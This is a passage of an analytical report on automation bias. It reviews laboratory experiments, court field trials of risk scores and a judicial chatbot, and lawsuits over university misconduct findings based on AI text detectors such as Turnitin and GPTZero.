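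Information about a criminal past had a stronger effect. In a second task, 51% of those who picked someone chose the candidate who had supposedly committed similar crimes, compared with 33% expected by chance. However, the two tasks used different faces, and most participants did badly on an attention check, so some may not have noticed the scores.

### Teachers who see a detector score

None of these experiments involved an AI text detector. The study closest to Jana's case is *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* (July 2026). In it, teachers judge student writing that comes with a detection report putting the AI content at either 7% or 87%. The study also examines visual risk cues in the report.

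If the detector is reliable, a teacher should be more suspicious at 87% than at 7%, so a difference between the two groups would not be enough to show automation bias. A stronger test would include essays of known origin and give teachers other evidence, such as drafts, that contradicted some of the scores.

There seems to be no comparable experiment with journal editors or misconduct boards, so any estimate of how often they uphold an incorrect AI flag has to rely on studies of other tasks.

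### Experts who give AI too little weight

Some professionals give AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists did this, and that AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which is the same mistake as counting two similar detectors as separate evidence.

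The radiologists performed better when they had contextual information that the AI didn't have. If misconduct boards are similar, they would gain more from a student's drafts than from another detector score. But giving an AI too little weight doesn't catch its errors, because a reviewer who gives every prediction half the weight it deserves will still move in the wrong direction when the AI is wrong.

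People can also follow a machine too much and too little in the same experiment. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had 129 people judge pairs of faces, then see a simulated system's answer and decide again. Participants knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its answers raised their accuracy from 65% to 79%, but they would have done much better by always following it.

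But on the pairs where the system was wrong, its answer reduced their accuracy by 31% to 45% of its starting level, depending on how long they had seen the faces. They were overruling correct answers and accepting wrong ones.

Participants seem to have relied more on their own confidence than on the quality of the advice. When their first answer was a guess, they switched to the system's answer on 30% of pairs where it was right and 33% where it was wrong. When they had felt certain, they switched on 6.7% of pairs in both cases. These rates are only a rough guide to how well people spotted errors, because they include pairs on which the person already agreed with the system.

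Ideally, a person working with a machine would correct its errors and defer to it when it is right, so that the two together do better than either alone. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* notes that in the few studies of such teams in one-to-one face matching, performance fell far short of this ideal.

### Direction, difficulty, experience and accountability

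The experiments differ in several ways that could explain why some reviewers trust AI too much and others too little, but few experiments varied more than one of these factors at a time.

Only the Greek experiment shows that the direction of an error changes the effect of an AI label. In Howard and colleagues' study, labels moved people by similar amounts in both directions. If the Greek result extends to misconduct cases, a board would be slower to reject a wrong accusation from a detector than the same accusation from a lecturer, because a false flag is the harsh error. But an accusation of cheating is more serious than a low mark, and might make reviewers more careful. Goulas and colleagues recommend testing other starting marks, smaller errors and marks near the pass line before generalising.

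*Difficulty* is a better-supported explanation. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that an algorithm's answers swayed people more when masks made faces harder to compare. Hua's participants changed their minds most often when they were least sure. Since most people find it hard to tell from the prose alone whether AI wrote an essay, lecturers are probably easy to sway. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the Greek teachers deferred even when they had a checklist that gave them the answer.

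Experience doesn't reliably protect people from accepting an AI's mistakes. DHInsights describes experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI wrongly predicted which invented patients would respond well to a treatment. Doctors saw how the patients fared but failed to notice the mistake, and did no better than lay people had in an earlier study. In one experiment the treatment had no effect, and the doctors missed that too. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people lost confidence in a model after seeing it err, but feedback can't have that effect if people don't recognise the errors.

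Stewart and Kukucka cite the only study they know of that directly compares how prone forensic experts and novices are to bias. In that study, misleading information affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally. They also note that professional face examiners tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which offers some protection against false accusations. But many people who use face recognition are not trained examiners. According to a report they cite, only 5% of the FBI agents who used it had completed formal training.

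The evidence on accountability is the thinnest. None of the experiments with teachers, fingerprints or faces varied whether people had to answer for their decisions. The fingerprint examiners, who thought their cases were real, made few false identifications but missed many true matches. They may have been cautious because a false identification would have had worse consequences for them, but the poor quality of the prints could also explain these results. Accountability could even increase deference if following the machine is easier to defend than overruling it. Trials with sitting judges come closer to testing the effect of accountability, because judges have to answer for what they decide.

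## Field evidence from judges given AI advice

Judges have to answer for their decisions, which can put people in jail, so field trials in working courts test AI advice under pressures that a seven-minute survey can't reproduce. Researchers have run such trials in the United States, where judges saw predictions of how defendants would behave, and in Pakistan, where judges had a chatbot for legal research and drafting. None of the trials involved an AI verdict on who wrote a text or what someone did.

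### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant on a *signature bond*, which requires no money, or to require a deposit, known as *cash bail*. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a scoring tool meant to inform that decision. It uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate two risks on a scale of 1 to 6: that they will miss a court date and that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a high risk of violence. A fixed formula then turns these scores into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

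The PSA is AI only in a loose sense. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that the PSA's weights seem to come from an ordinary statistical regression, rounded to whole numbers to make scoring easier.

The trial ran for two and a half years, according to a 2019 county memo, Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*. The judge saw the PSA report for a randomly chosen half of eligible defendants. Defendants didn't know which half they were in, so the report could affect their later behaviour only through the judge's decision.

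Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. They had the PSA's recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it, so they could tell how often judges would have agreed with it anyway.

| Share of all cases | PSA not shown | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
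| Signature bond, against a recommendation of cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail, against a recommendation of a signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail in total | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge agreed with the software three-quarters of the time when shown its recommendation, but most of that agreement would have occurred anyway, so the right-hand column alone overstates the software's influence. The figure quoted earlier for Catalonia, where officials disagreed with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, has no comparison with decisions made without the software's advice.

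The judge's accuracy did not improve significantly, whether the outcome was a new crime, a violent crime or a missed court date. The judge also did not become clearly better at choosing which recommendations to override. The analysis counts every decision as either right or wrong, so if the error rate really stayed the same while decisions moved towards the recommendations, the PSA must have caused about as many errors as it prevented.

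These were interim results from one county. *Abbreviated Dane County A2JLab PSA DMF Summary Report*, by Danser, Greiner and colleagues, summarizes the trial's final report and gives similar results. Court commissioners' decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations, with no corresponding change in new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended, or racial fairness.

The interim analysis also excluded repeat arrests so that a judge's experience of a defendant's earlier case could not affect the comparison. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) warns that results from first arrests may not hold for everyone the court sees. In a larger set of 4,445 people arrested in the county, 968 had at least two cases.

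### Counting errors that nobody observes

When a judge demands cash bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done on a signature bond. Because of this *selective labels problem*, researchers can't count the false positives, which here are the people who had to post bail unnecessarily. Misconduct boards have a similar problem with the students they punish.

Ben-Michael and colleagues get around it by measuring only the difference between the two groups. Because the trial assigned cases at random, about the same share of each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose that share is *N* people in every 100. Without the PSA, the judge gives signature bonds to 56 of them, and with it to 58. The researchers can observe both numbers, because these people were released and not arrested again. The unnecessary demands for bail are then:

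without the PSA: *N* − 56

with the PSA: *N* − 58

The PSA has spared two people in every 100, whatever *N* is. The researchers don't need this trick for the opposite error, a signature bond for someone who then commits a crime, because they can see it directly.

No court let the PSA make the decisions itself, so the researchers could calculate only upper and lower limits on what would have happened. They still found that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. In the published version, Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the judge is preferable to the PSA if one unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data don't settle which is better.

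The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to decide. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's. This result is weak evidence about current models, or about what a model could do with the full case file.

### A second trial, in Utah

In Utah, judges make the first bail decision without a hearing, using a file that contains the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account and whatever criminal record the judge looks up. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, in which some files included the PSA and others did not.

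The Utah judges were harsher than the tool, whereas those in Dane County were more lenient. The Utah judges set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases when they weren't given the PSA and 46.1% when they were. Overall agreement with the tool rose from about 42% to 48%, a similar shift to Dane County's. But in Utah the overall outcome also changed, with release without cash bail rising from about 18% of cases to 24%.

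Whether that was an improvement depends partly on values. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released, but doesn't show whether bail would change that. Bail might prevent a new crime, make no difference or make one more likely. Imai and colleagues therefore assigned weights to the burden of bail, the harm of new crimes and the regret of having detained someone needlessly. The more weight they gave the burden of bail, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA. In an authorship dispute, by contrast, the board's values may affect the penalty but not whether Jana wrote her essay.

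### Judges who override risk scores

Researchers have also used court records to study which recommendations judges reject. A judge may reject a recommendation without disagreeing with its prediction, because sentencing decisions may also depend on deterrence or just punishment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the *omitted payoff problem*. It is smaller where the law lets bail judges consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest.

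Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2025 study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which some bail judges did better than the algorithm they were overriding. These judges seemed to use facts the algorithm lacked well. They were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or a violent charge involving an adult victim. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. The study covered only 62 judges, but it fits the earlier distinction between evidence that a machine has already processed and evidence that it hasn't.

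Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied sentencing judges in Virginia who received a tool's recommendation on whether to divert an offender from prison. The judges often departed from it. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool implied, while Black defendants received longer ones. Always following the tool would probably have sent fewer people to prison but slightly increased reoffending.

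Overrides might do more harm when the algorithm is better. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and compared it with the judges who had decided them. Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. In simulations, the model's release decisions could have cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. A high override rate is therefore not enough to tell whether a judge is correcting a poor tool or ignoring a good one.

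### The Pakistan trial

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report the largest trial with judges. They tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot they built for Pakistan's trial courts from OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. For each question, it searches about 129,000 judgments and statutes, passes the ten best-matching extracts to the model, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

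The trial randomly assigned 1,559 judges from 118 district courts to three groups:

- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it for judicial work;
- 180 received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law;
- 182 received only the general course.

The judges had volunteered, but they made up about half of the country's trial judiciary. Those with the specific training submitted about 212 prompts each to JudgeGPT, compared with about 25 among judges who had access but took only the general course.

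Districts with more judges in the first wave of specific training later resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, where about 20% of judges were in that wave, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average. This estimate compares districts rather than the three groups, because court records were available only by district and only up to the end of 2024, and the two smaller groups didn't begin their courses until February 2025. It therefore combines the effects of the chatbot and the training, and it relies on districts with more and fewer trained judges being otherwise comparable.

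A rise of 20 percentage points in exposure was associated with about 0.15 fewer appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, a drop of less than 1%. Mehmood and colleagues call this result suggestive because it is not statistically significant after their strictest corrections. It will be years before they know how often higher courts overturned the decisions.

The study also found little sign that the judges' written opinions got worse. A GPT model compared opinions written by the same judge before and after the training. It rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the specific training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who did not know which opinion was which agreed with the model about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. These ratings don't establish that the judges decided correctly, since a clear and well-organised opinion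 can still reach the wrong result.

In nearly 60% of the prompts in the usage logs, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In about a fifth, they had already reached a conclusion and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, they left part of the substance to JudgeGPT, for example by asking it which decision was right or having it write the reasoning with little input. Deference is most likely in this last group, but the logs don't show whether judges checked the answers before using them.

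The trial measured output and appeals, but it did not test how judges respond to wrong advice, because nobody planted errors in JudgeGPT's answers or recorded which answers were wrong. A judge who accepted a false statement of law and closed the case quickly would have added to the 6.3%, and the mistake would have shown up only if a party noticed it and appealed.

### Why field and laboratory results seem to disagree

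Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that AI tools have so far changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all. They add that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance and should ease fears of automation bias. Their review isn't systematic, and most of the research comes from the United States. Its conclusion seems at first to conflict with the findings that students followed a wrong instruction 65% of the time and that the Greek teachers corrected less of a harsh error when they thought it came from an AI.

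The evidence only partly supports the explanation that judges ignore the scores. Judges rejected many recommendations, and in Virginia the tool's influence shrank over time. But in both PSA trials, the scores moved decisions about six points towards the recommendations. If judges had ignored the scores completely, agreement with the recommendations would have been the same in both groups.

Accountability could make judges more independent than volunteers. These trials can't show whether it does, because the judges were equally accountable with and without the score.

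Another explanation is that a risk score differs from a verdict on past fact. A bail judge already has the charges and can usually look up the criminal record, so the PSA mostly summarises familiar information. The judge must also still decide how much risk is acceptable. A detector score seems to answer the exact question a misconduct board has to decide, which people find hard to answer from the prose alone, so it could well influence the board more than the PSA influences a judge.

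Laboratory studies of risk scores also find modest effects, which gives this explanation some support. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one in which participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The kind of advice may therefore explain more of the contrast than whether the setting is a laboratory or a courtroom. A field trial with detector scores or face matches would test this properly, but none of the trials described here used them.

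Risk scores are also fairly weak predictors, so judges have good reason not to follow them closely. One common measure is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend or miss court than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would give a value of 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1. In a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, values ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

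The third explanation is that *errors are invisible in the field*. The Greek experiment showed teachers only wrong marks, so any deference made the results worse. A court trial mixes right and wrong advice, and nobody can tell whether the advice was right in cases where the judge sets bail. Suppose advice changes a judge's mind in 10 cases out of 100, correcting five errors and introducing five. A field trial would correctly find no effect on accuracy, and a laboratory study that gave the same judge only wrong advice would correctly find harmful deference.

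This explanation depends only on what each kind of study can measure, not on any difference between judges and other people. It also means that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi go too far in treating frequent overrides as reassurance about automation bias. By the test set out at the start, reliance is sound if people agree with a machine less often when it is wrong. The Dane County judge overrode many recommendations, but did not become clearly better at rejecting the wrong ones after seeing them. The trials show that these tools haven't taken over bail decisions, but not that judges catch an AI's mistakes.

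### Rulings that judges withdrew

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings that contained AI-generated errors, including allegations nobody had made, quotations that did not exist and incorrect outcomes for other cases.

The litigants, rather than the courts, found the mistakes. They had a strong reason to read the rulings closely, and they could check an invented quotation against the source. A misjudged risk, a weak but plausible line of reasoning, or a detector's false flag can't be checked that way. Two incidents can't show how often AI errors get into rulings, and the errors people discover are probably the easiest to spot.

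The R Street Institute attributes the withdrawn rulings to automation bias. If so, they look like the weak form of the bias described by Jovchevski and colleagues, since evidence against the AI's text was available and the judges issued the rulings anyway. The institute also notes that judges face few formal consequences for such errors, while lawyers face sanctions. In January 2026, California's Senate passed a bill that would bar judges from delegating decisions to AI. Such a ban would cover a judge who asks a chatbot to decide a case, but it would be hard to enforce against one who skims the chatbot's draft and signs it.

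### How fair a human review appears

Courts and universities often defend their use of AI by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the public's view in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. In two experiments, 7,651 participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say.

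Participants saw decisions by an algorithm alone as less fair than human ones. Adding a human reviewer, even one who did very little, closed this gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

Chen and colleagues warn that institutions could use token oversight, or "human-washing", to make a flawed automated process look legitimate. This can happen even if the institution doesn't intend it. If a misconduct board's letter to Jana mentions that a lecturer reviewed the detector's score, outsiders may find the process equally fair whether the lecturer spent an hour on her drafts or a minute on the report. Jana might see it differently, since the experiments only measured how people judge decisions about others. A lack of public complaints is therefore poor evidence that a university's reviewers are checking the detector's results.

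## University misconduct boards and AI detectors

In late 2024, an academic integrity officer and a group of faculty at Adelphi University, on Long Island, reviewed an accusation against a first-year student whose essay Turnitin had scored as 100% AI. They upheld the accusation, but a judge later annulled it. Her opinion shows in unusual detail how a detector's result can lead to a penalty and how little checking the process requires.

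### Newby v. Adelphi University

The student, Orion Newby, is autistic and belonged to Bridges, an academic support programme at Adelphi for students with autism and similar conditions. Judge Randy Sue Marber sets out the events in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026). On 7 November 2024, Newby submitted an essay for a world history course after working on it with a Bridges tutor. Ten days later his professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero.

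On 20 November, Oelze met with Newby and asked whether he had used Grammarly, a writing assistant that can correct grammar and generate text. Oelze reported that Newby denied fabricating the essay with AI but said he had used Grammarly. According to Newsday, Newby says he told Oelze that a tutor had helped him with grammar. Oelze filed a violation report the same day, citing the Turnitin score and a voice in the essay that he did not associate with Newby "or any college student". He recommended a three-hour course on academic integrity.

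Newby objected in writing that day. His parents had run the essay through Grammarly's AI detector and ZeroGPT (a different product from GPTZero), and both classified it as human-written. On 3 December the academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe, sent Newby a notice that began "Oelze has found you responsible". It ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or be barred from registering for courses. Newsday reports that a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion.

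The notice seems to have surprised Oelze. He emailed Newby the next day that he had expected the integrity office to decide for itself, but that its system seemed to treat students as responsible "unless you contest the claim again". The office had adopted Oelze's decision instead of making its own. Newby appealed, saying he had received neither a fair hearing nor the adviser that the university's rules promised. LaCombe rejected the appeal two days later, saying a group of faculty had found that Oelze's evidence and reasoning met the university's standards.

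Newby went to court in July 2025, and Marber ruled for him on 28 January 2026. She annulled the violation, rescinded the sanction and ordered Adelphi to expunge his record. She did not award the tuition refund and costs he had asked for. His mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs.

### What the court decided about the detector

Marber sits on the New York Supreme Court, which is a state trial court despite its name, so her decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Many reports wrongly describe the case as federal, an error that GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) corrects. GradPilot sells essay checks, so it has an interest in the subject. Newby brought an Article 78 proceeding, which LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) describes as a way to ask whether an institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules.

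Marber found that Oelze's email had at least weakened the accusation, so the finding against Newby was "without valid basis and devoid of reason". She also held that Adelphi had broken its own code of conduct by denying him an adviser. The code promised him a meaningful opportunity to be heard and a decision based on the preponderance of the information (more likely than not), but LaCombe had not considered the two detector results in his favour. LaCombe had also both issued the decision and ruled on the appeal, which made Newby's right to appeal meaningless.

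The judge said almost nothing about the detector itself. She did not find Turnitin inaccurate, forbid Adelphi to use it, hold that a score needs corroboration or decide who wrote the essay. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) reported that she had found the allegations "completely false", but those words are not in her opinion, and Newsday attributes them to Newby. She objected that LaCombe had ignored the other two detectors, but she did not hold that their results outweighed Turnitin's. Whether they do would depend on how often each tool errs and whether the tools make the same mistakes.

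The reasoning about the email is the most open to doubt, because Oelze criticised the office's procedure and encouraged Newby to contest the finding but did not write that he had changed his mind about the essay. The other faults are clearer, although Adelphi argued that a separate academic integrity code governed the case. A university could fix all of these faults by allowing advisers, reading the student's evidence and having someone new hear appeals, but it would still not know how often its detector flags honest students.

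### Who has to test the evidence

The University of Minnesota gave Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, a much fuller procedure before expelling him. In August 2024, Yang took an eight-hour qualifying exam that banned AI tools. According to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), the graders thought his answers differed from his earlier writing and used ideas not covered in class. They then compared his answers with ChatGPT's and found nearly identical examples and phrasing. The table compares his case with Newby's.

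| Step | Newby, Adelphi | Yang, Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence | Turnitin score and professor's impression | Graders' impressions and comparison with ChatGPT |
| Student's reply | Written objections and two other detector results | 35-page response |
| Hearing | None described in the opinion | Five-member panel, with an advocate and witnesses |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not | More likely than not |
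| Sanction | Plagiarism workshop | Expulsion |
| Internal appeal | Same officer | A vice provost |
| Court | Annulled the finding | Upheld the expulsion |

As the courts and the press have described them, neither procedure required anyone to test the evidence of AI use. A hearing lets the accused challenge that evidence, but it does not by itself require the university to show that its method works.

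Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, the closest anyone came to a test, but the chair stopped him, explaining that the committee "does not create new evidence". The panel needed to know how closely ChatGPT's answers resemble those of students who have not used it, since two competent answers to the same question often share examples and terms. An improvised demonstration might not have proved much, but the university could have found out before the hearing by comparing ChatGPT's answers with exams that other students had written under supervision.

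GradPilot lists GPTZero as part of the case against Yang, but Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. It trusted the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. Its other reasons were irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony. A panel can assess some of these points directly, without a detector. But the graders' ability to recognise AI writing has an error rate, as a detector does, and the panel accepted that ability without testing it.

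### The cases students lost and the cases still open

Newby is the only student in GradPilot's tracker with a clear win.

| Case | Court | Evidence of AI use | Latest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newby v. Adelphi | New York state | Turnitin, 100% | Student won, January 2026 |
| Harris v. Hingham (a high school) | Federal, Massachusetts | Teacher's judgment | Court refused to raise the grade or remove the detention, November 2024 |
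| Yang v. University of Minnesota | Federal and Minnesota state | Graders, ChatGPT comparison, GPTZero | Federal suit dismissed, October 2025; expulsion upheld, February 2026 |
| Rignol v. Yale | Federal, Connecticut | GPTZero, ChatGPT comparison, length | Injunction denied, May 2025; still pending in August 2026 |
| Doe v. University of Michigan | Federal, Michigan | Instructor's judgment, AI comparison | Injunction denied, May 2026; student refused anonymity |
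| Kato v. Palo Alto (a school district) | Federal, California | Turnitin, 76% | Filed May 2026, pending |

A federal court dismissed Yang's suit without prejudice, partly because he had not yet used all his remedies in Minnesota, so he may be able to bring it again. He also brought a privacy complaint, and a State of Minnesota document records his allegation that university staff gave his private data to an outside AI detector and to ChatGPT without his consent.

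eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a teaching assistant flagged one of 72 final exams in a Yale course for executives, partly because it was unusually long. A professor then ran the text through GPTZero, which rated several answers as probably AI-written. He also found that one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's and that the student, Thierry Rignol, had done relatively badly on the question where AI helped least. The teaching team doubted that anyone could write so much polished text in four hours, but did not test this. Rignol, who is French, replied that GPTZero is biased against non-native speakers of English.

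Yale had asked the student several times for the Word file behind his PDF. He didn't tell the Honor Committee until the hearing that he had used Apple Pages, and he supplied that file an hour later. The committee then wanted to examine his laptop, and he asked to do this the following week. That evening the committee suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming", without deciding whether he had used AI. Later that month it also found that he had broken the exam rules and gave him an F.

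The suspension therefore didn't depend on GPTZero being right. Asking for files is a good way to get evidence that the detector hasn't processed, and a judge has been openly sceptical of Rignol's explanation for the delay. But a student who is confused, badly advised or slow to answer can be guilty of not cooperating even if he wrote every word of his exam. Boards that treat poor cooperation as an offence should consider it separately from authorship, as Yale's committee did at first.

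Law360's *Judge Won’t Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports that the judge denied Rignol an injunction because she thought he had not shown the right kind of injury, since reinstating him would neither exonerate him nor keep the suspension from becoming known. The denial therefore does not show that the accusation was sound. Steele's *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the judge paused the exchange of evidence while she considered Yale's request to dismiss the case. By August 2026 the case had 125 docket entries, and no trial was near.

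The Michigan case involves no named detector. The student, who has anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder, says her instructor mistook her formal style for AI writing. Her complaint also objects to a "circular methodology", in which the instructor gave an AI the student's outline and treated the similarity between its output and her essay as proof. If this happened, the objection is strong. Two texts built from the same outline will resemble each other whoever wrote them, so the resemblance is almost no evidence of AI use. The Minnesota graders gave the AI only the exam questions, which makes for a better comparison, though still an untested one. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reported in July that the student could not sue under a pseudonym, so students who go to court to clear their names may first have to be publicly identified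 with the accusation.

In Palo Alto, a father sued after Turnitin gave his son's essay on *The Crucible* an AI score of 76%. He alleges that the detector flagged boys in the class far more often than girls, and that administrators scanned his son's handwritten rewrite without consent. The difference in flag rates could come from the software's errors or from a real difference in AI use. False positive rates for boys and girls on essays of known origin would be much stronger evidence, but one class is too small to provide them.

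### Why courts rarely ask who wrote the essay

New York judges overturn a private university's disciplinary decision only if the university acted arbitrarily, broke its own rules or imposed a penalty that shocks the conscience. About ten weeks after Newby's victory, Cohen (2026) applied this test in *Fisher v New York Univ* to the case of a nursing student dismissed for exam cheating that did not involve AI. He quoted an earlier ruling that universities' decisions rest on "highly specialized professional judgment", which they are usually better placed than courts to exercise. He upheld the dismissal because New York University had followed its rules and had computer records to support its finding.

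Public universities such as Minnesota must also respect constitutional rights, but the federal court in Yang's case applied a similarly strict standard, under which it would intervene only in "truly egregious and extraordinary" circumstances. The court decided that the notice, advocate, hearing and appeal Yang had received were enough.

This restraint makes sense when a judgment calls for academic expertise, such as whether a doctoral exam deserves to pass. But a history professor has no special knowledge of how often a detector like Turnitin is wrong, so it makes less sense for a court to defer to his reading of a score.

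Some evidence of AI use can be checked without a detector. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (Ali, 2026) reports that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references. Anyone can check whether a reference exists. A fabricated reference doesn't prove who wrote the surrounding text, but most universities treat it as misconduct in itself.

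### Ombudsmen and mass accusations

Few students can spend what Newby's family did, but some succeed without a lawsuit. In October 2026, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for allegedly AI-generated work (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*).

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's procedures can complain for free to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. This ombudsman reviews whether the university followed fair procedures and reached a reasonable decision, but by law it can't overrule academic judgment. In 2025 it published summaries of several complaints about alleged AI use, some of which it upheld and others it rejected. Its guidance puts the burden of proof on the university, so a board that asks a student to explain away a detector's score has misplaced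 that burden. Like the courts, the ombudsman reviews the university's decision and does not investigate who wrote the essay.

Reviewing each case individually becomes harder when a university accuses many students at once. The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 suspected misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university said those figures were substantially overstated. Students told the ABC that investigators had asked for their notes and internet search histories, and some waited months for a result. The university said it dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. It stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025.

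The one-quarter dismissal rate is not the detector's error rate, because investigators may have dismissed some correct accusations for lack of proof and upheld some wrong ones. If every dismissal was right, hundreds of innocent students would have had to defend themselves, and the delay alone could have led a final-year student to lose a job.

### University policies and vendors' warnings

Universities differ on how much to trust AI detectors. GradPilot lists Vanderbilt, Waterloo, Michigan State and Yale among those that have disabled them or given them less weight, often because of false positives and concern about bias against non-native speakers. It quotes Michigan State's guidance that results are "potential indicators—not conclusive evidence" and should never be the sole basis for a finding. Adelphi, by contrast, defended Turnitin in court as "reliable, accurate and an important tool".

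A university that cancels its detector licence may not stop its staff from using detectors. GPTZero is open to anyone with a web browser, so a lecturer can paste in an essay without the university knowing which version ran or what threshold it used. A ban therefore needs to cover what evidence misconduct boards will accept, as well as what software the university buys.

Vendors such as Turnitin tell users not to make a detector's score the sole basis for action against a student. Turnitin's spokeswoman told Newsday that its product is "designed to be one, but not the only, tool". But vendors also use accuracy claims to sell their detectors. GradPilot describes US Federal Trade Commission action against Workado, which had advertised its detector as 98% accurate when it scored about 53% in testing.

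A rule against relying *solely* on a score is easy to satisfy. Adelphi could say it had complied, because Oelze also cited the essay's content, its voice and his ten years of grading. But he may have formed or strengthened those impressions after seeing the score, and nobody tested them either. A stricter rule would require some evidence that does not depend on the essay's wording, such as a missing source or an answer the student can't explain.

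Other universities allow a flag only as a reason to talk to the student. That is a reasonable use of imperfect evidence if the lecturer hasn't already decided whether the student is guilty and takes no further action when the student's answers are satisfactory. Newby's case also began with a conversation, and the lecturer filed his report the same day.

Dropping detectors doesn't solve the problem that led universities to buy them. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) cites research published by England's higher education regulator and Advance HE, which drew on 244 staff and 91 students. It found that students could use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism software, wants universities to assess how students develop and defend their work instead. Until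 they do, lecturers will still suspect students of using AI, and misconduct boards will have to handle those suspicions.

### When a flagged student confesses

Some instructors defend detectors by saying that, in their experience, students shown a high score usually admit to using AI. This is a serious argument, because guilty students know that a detector cannot produce a matching source and so have good reason to deny the charge. Such admissions would also give universities a way to learn whether a flag was right, which they mostly lack.

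But innocent people confess too. Russano, Meissner and colleagues tested this in 2005 by accusing students of cheating on a problem-solving task. An accomplice posing as a participant had led some of them to break the rules, and the others had done nothing wrong. When the experimenter only made the accusation, 46% of the guilty and 6% of the innocent signed a confession. When the experimenter also played down the offence and offered a deal, the figures rose to 87% and 43%. The added pressure produced more confessions but made each one weaker evidence of guilt, because guilty students went from being about eight times as likely to confess as innocent ones to about twice as likely.

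These rates come from a laboratory, but they show how confessions could mislead an instructor. Suppose a poor detector flags 900 AI-written essays and 900 honest ones, and instructors give every student the reassurance and the deal. At those rates, 783 guilty and 387 innocent students would confess. The instructors would find that 65% of flags led to admissions, although half of the flags were wrong and a third of the confessions were false. They might also assume that the students who denied it were lying, and so never notice the detector's errors.

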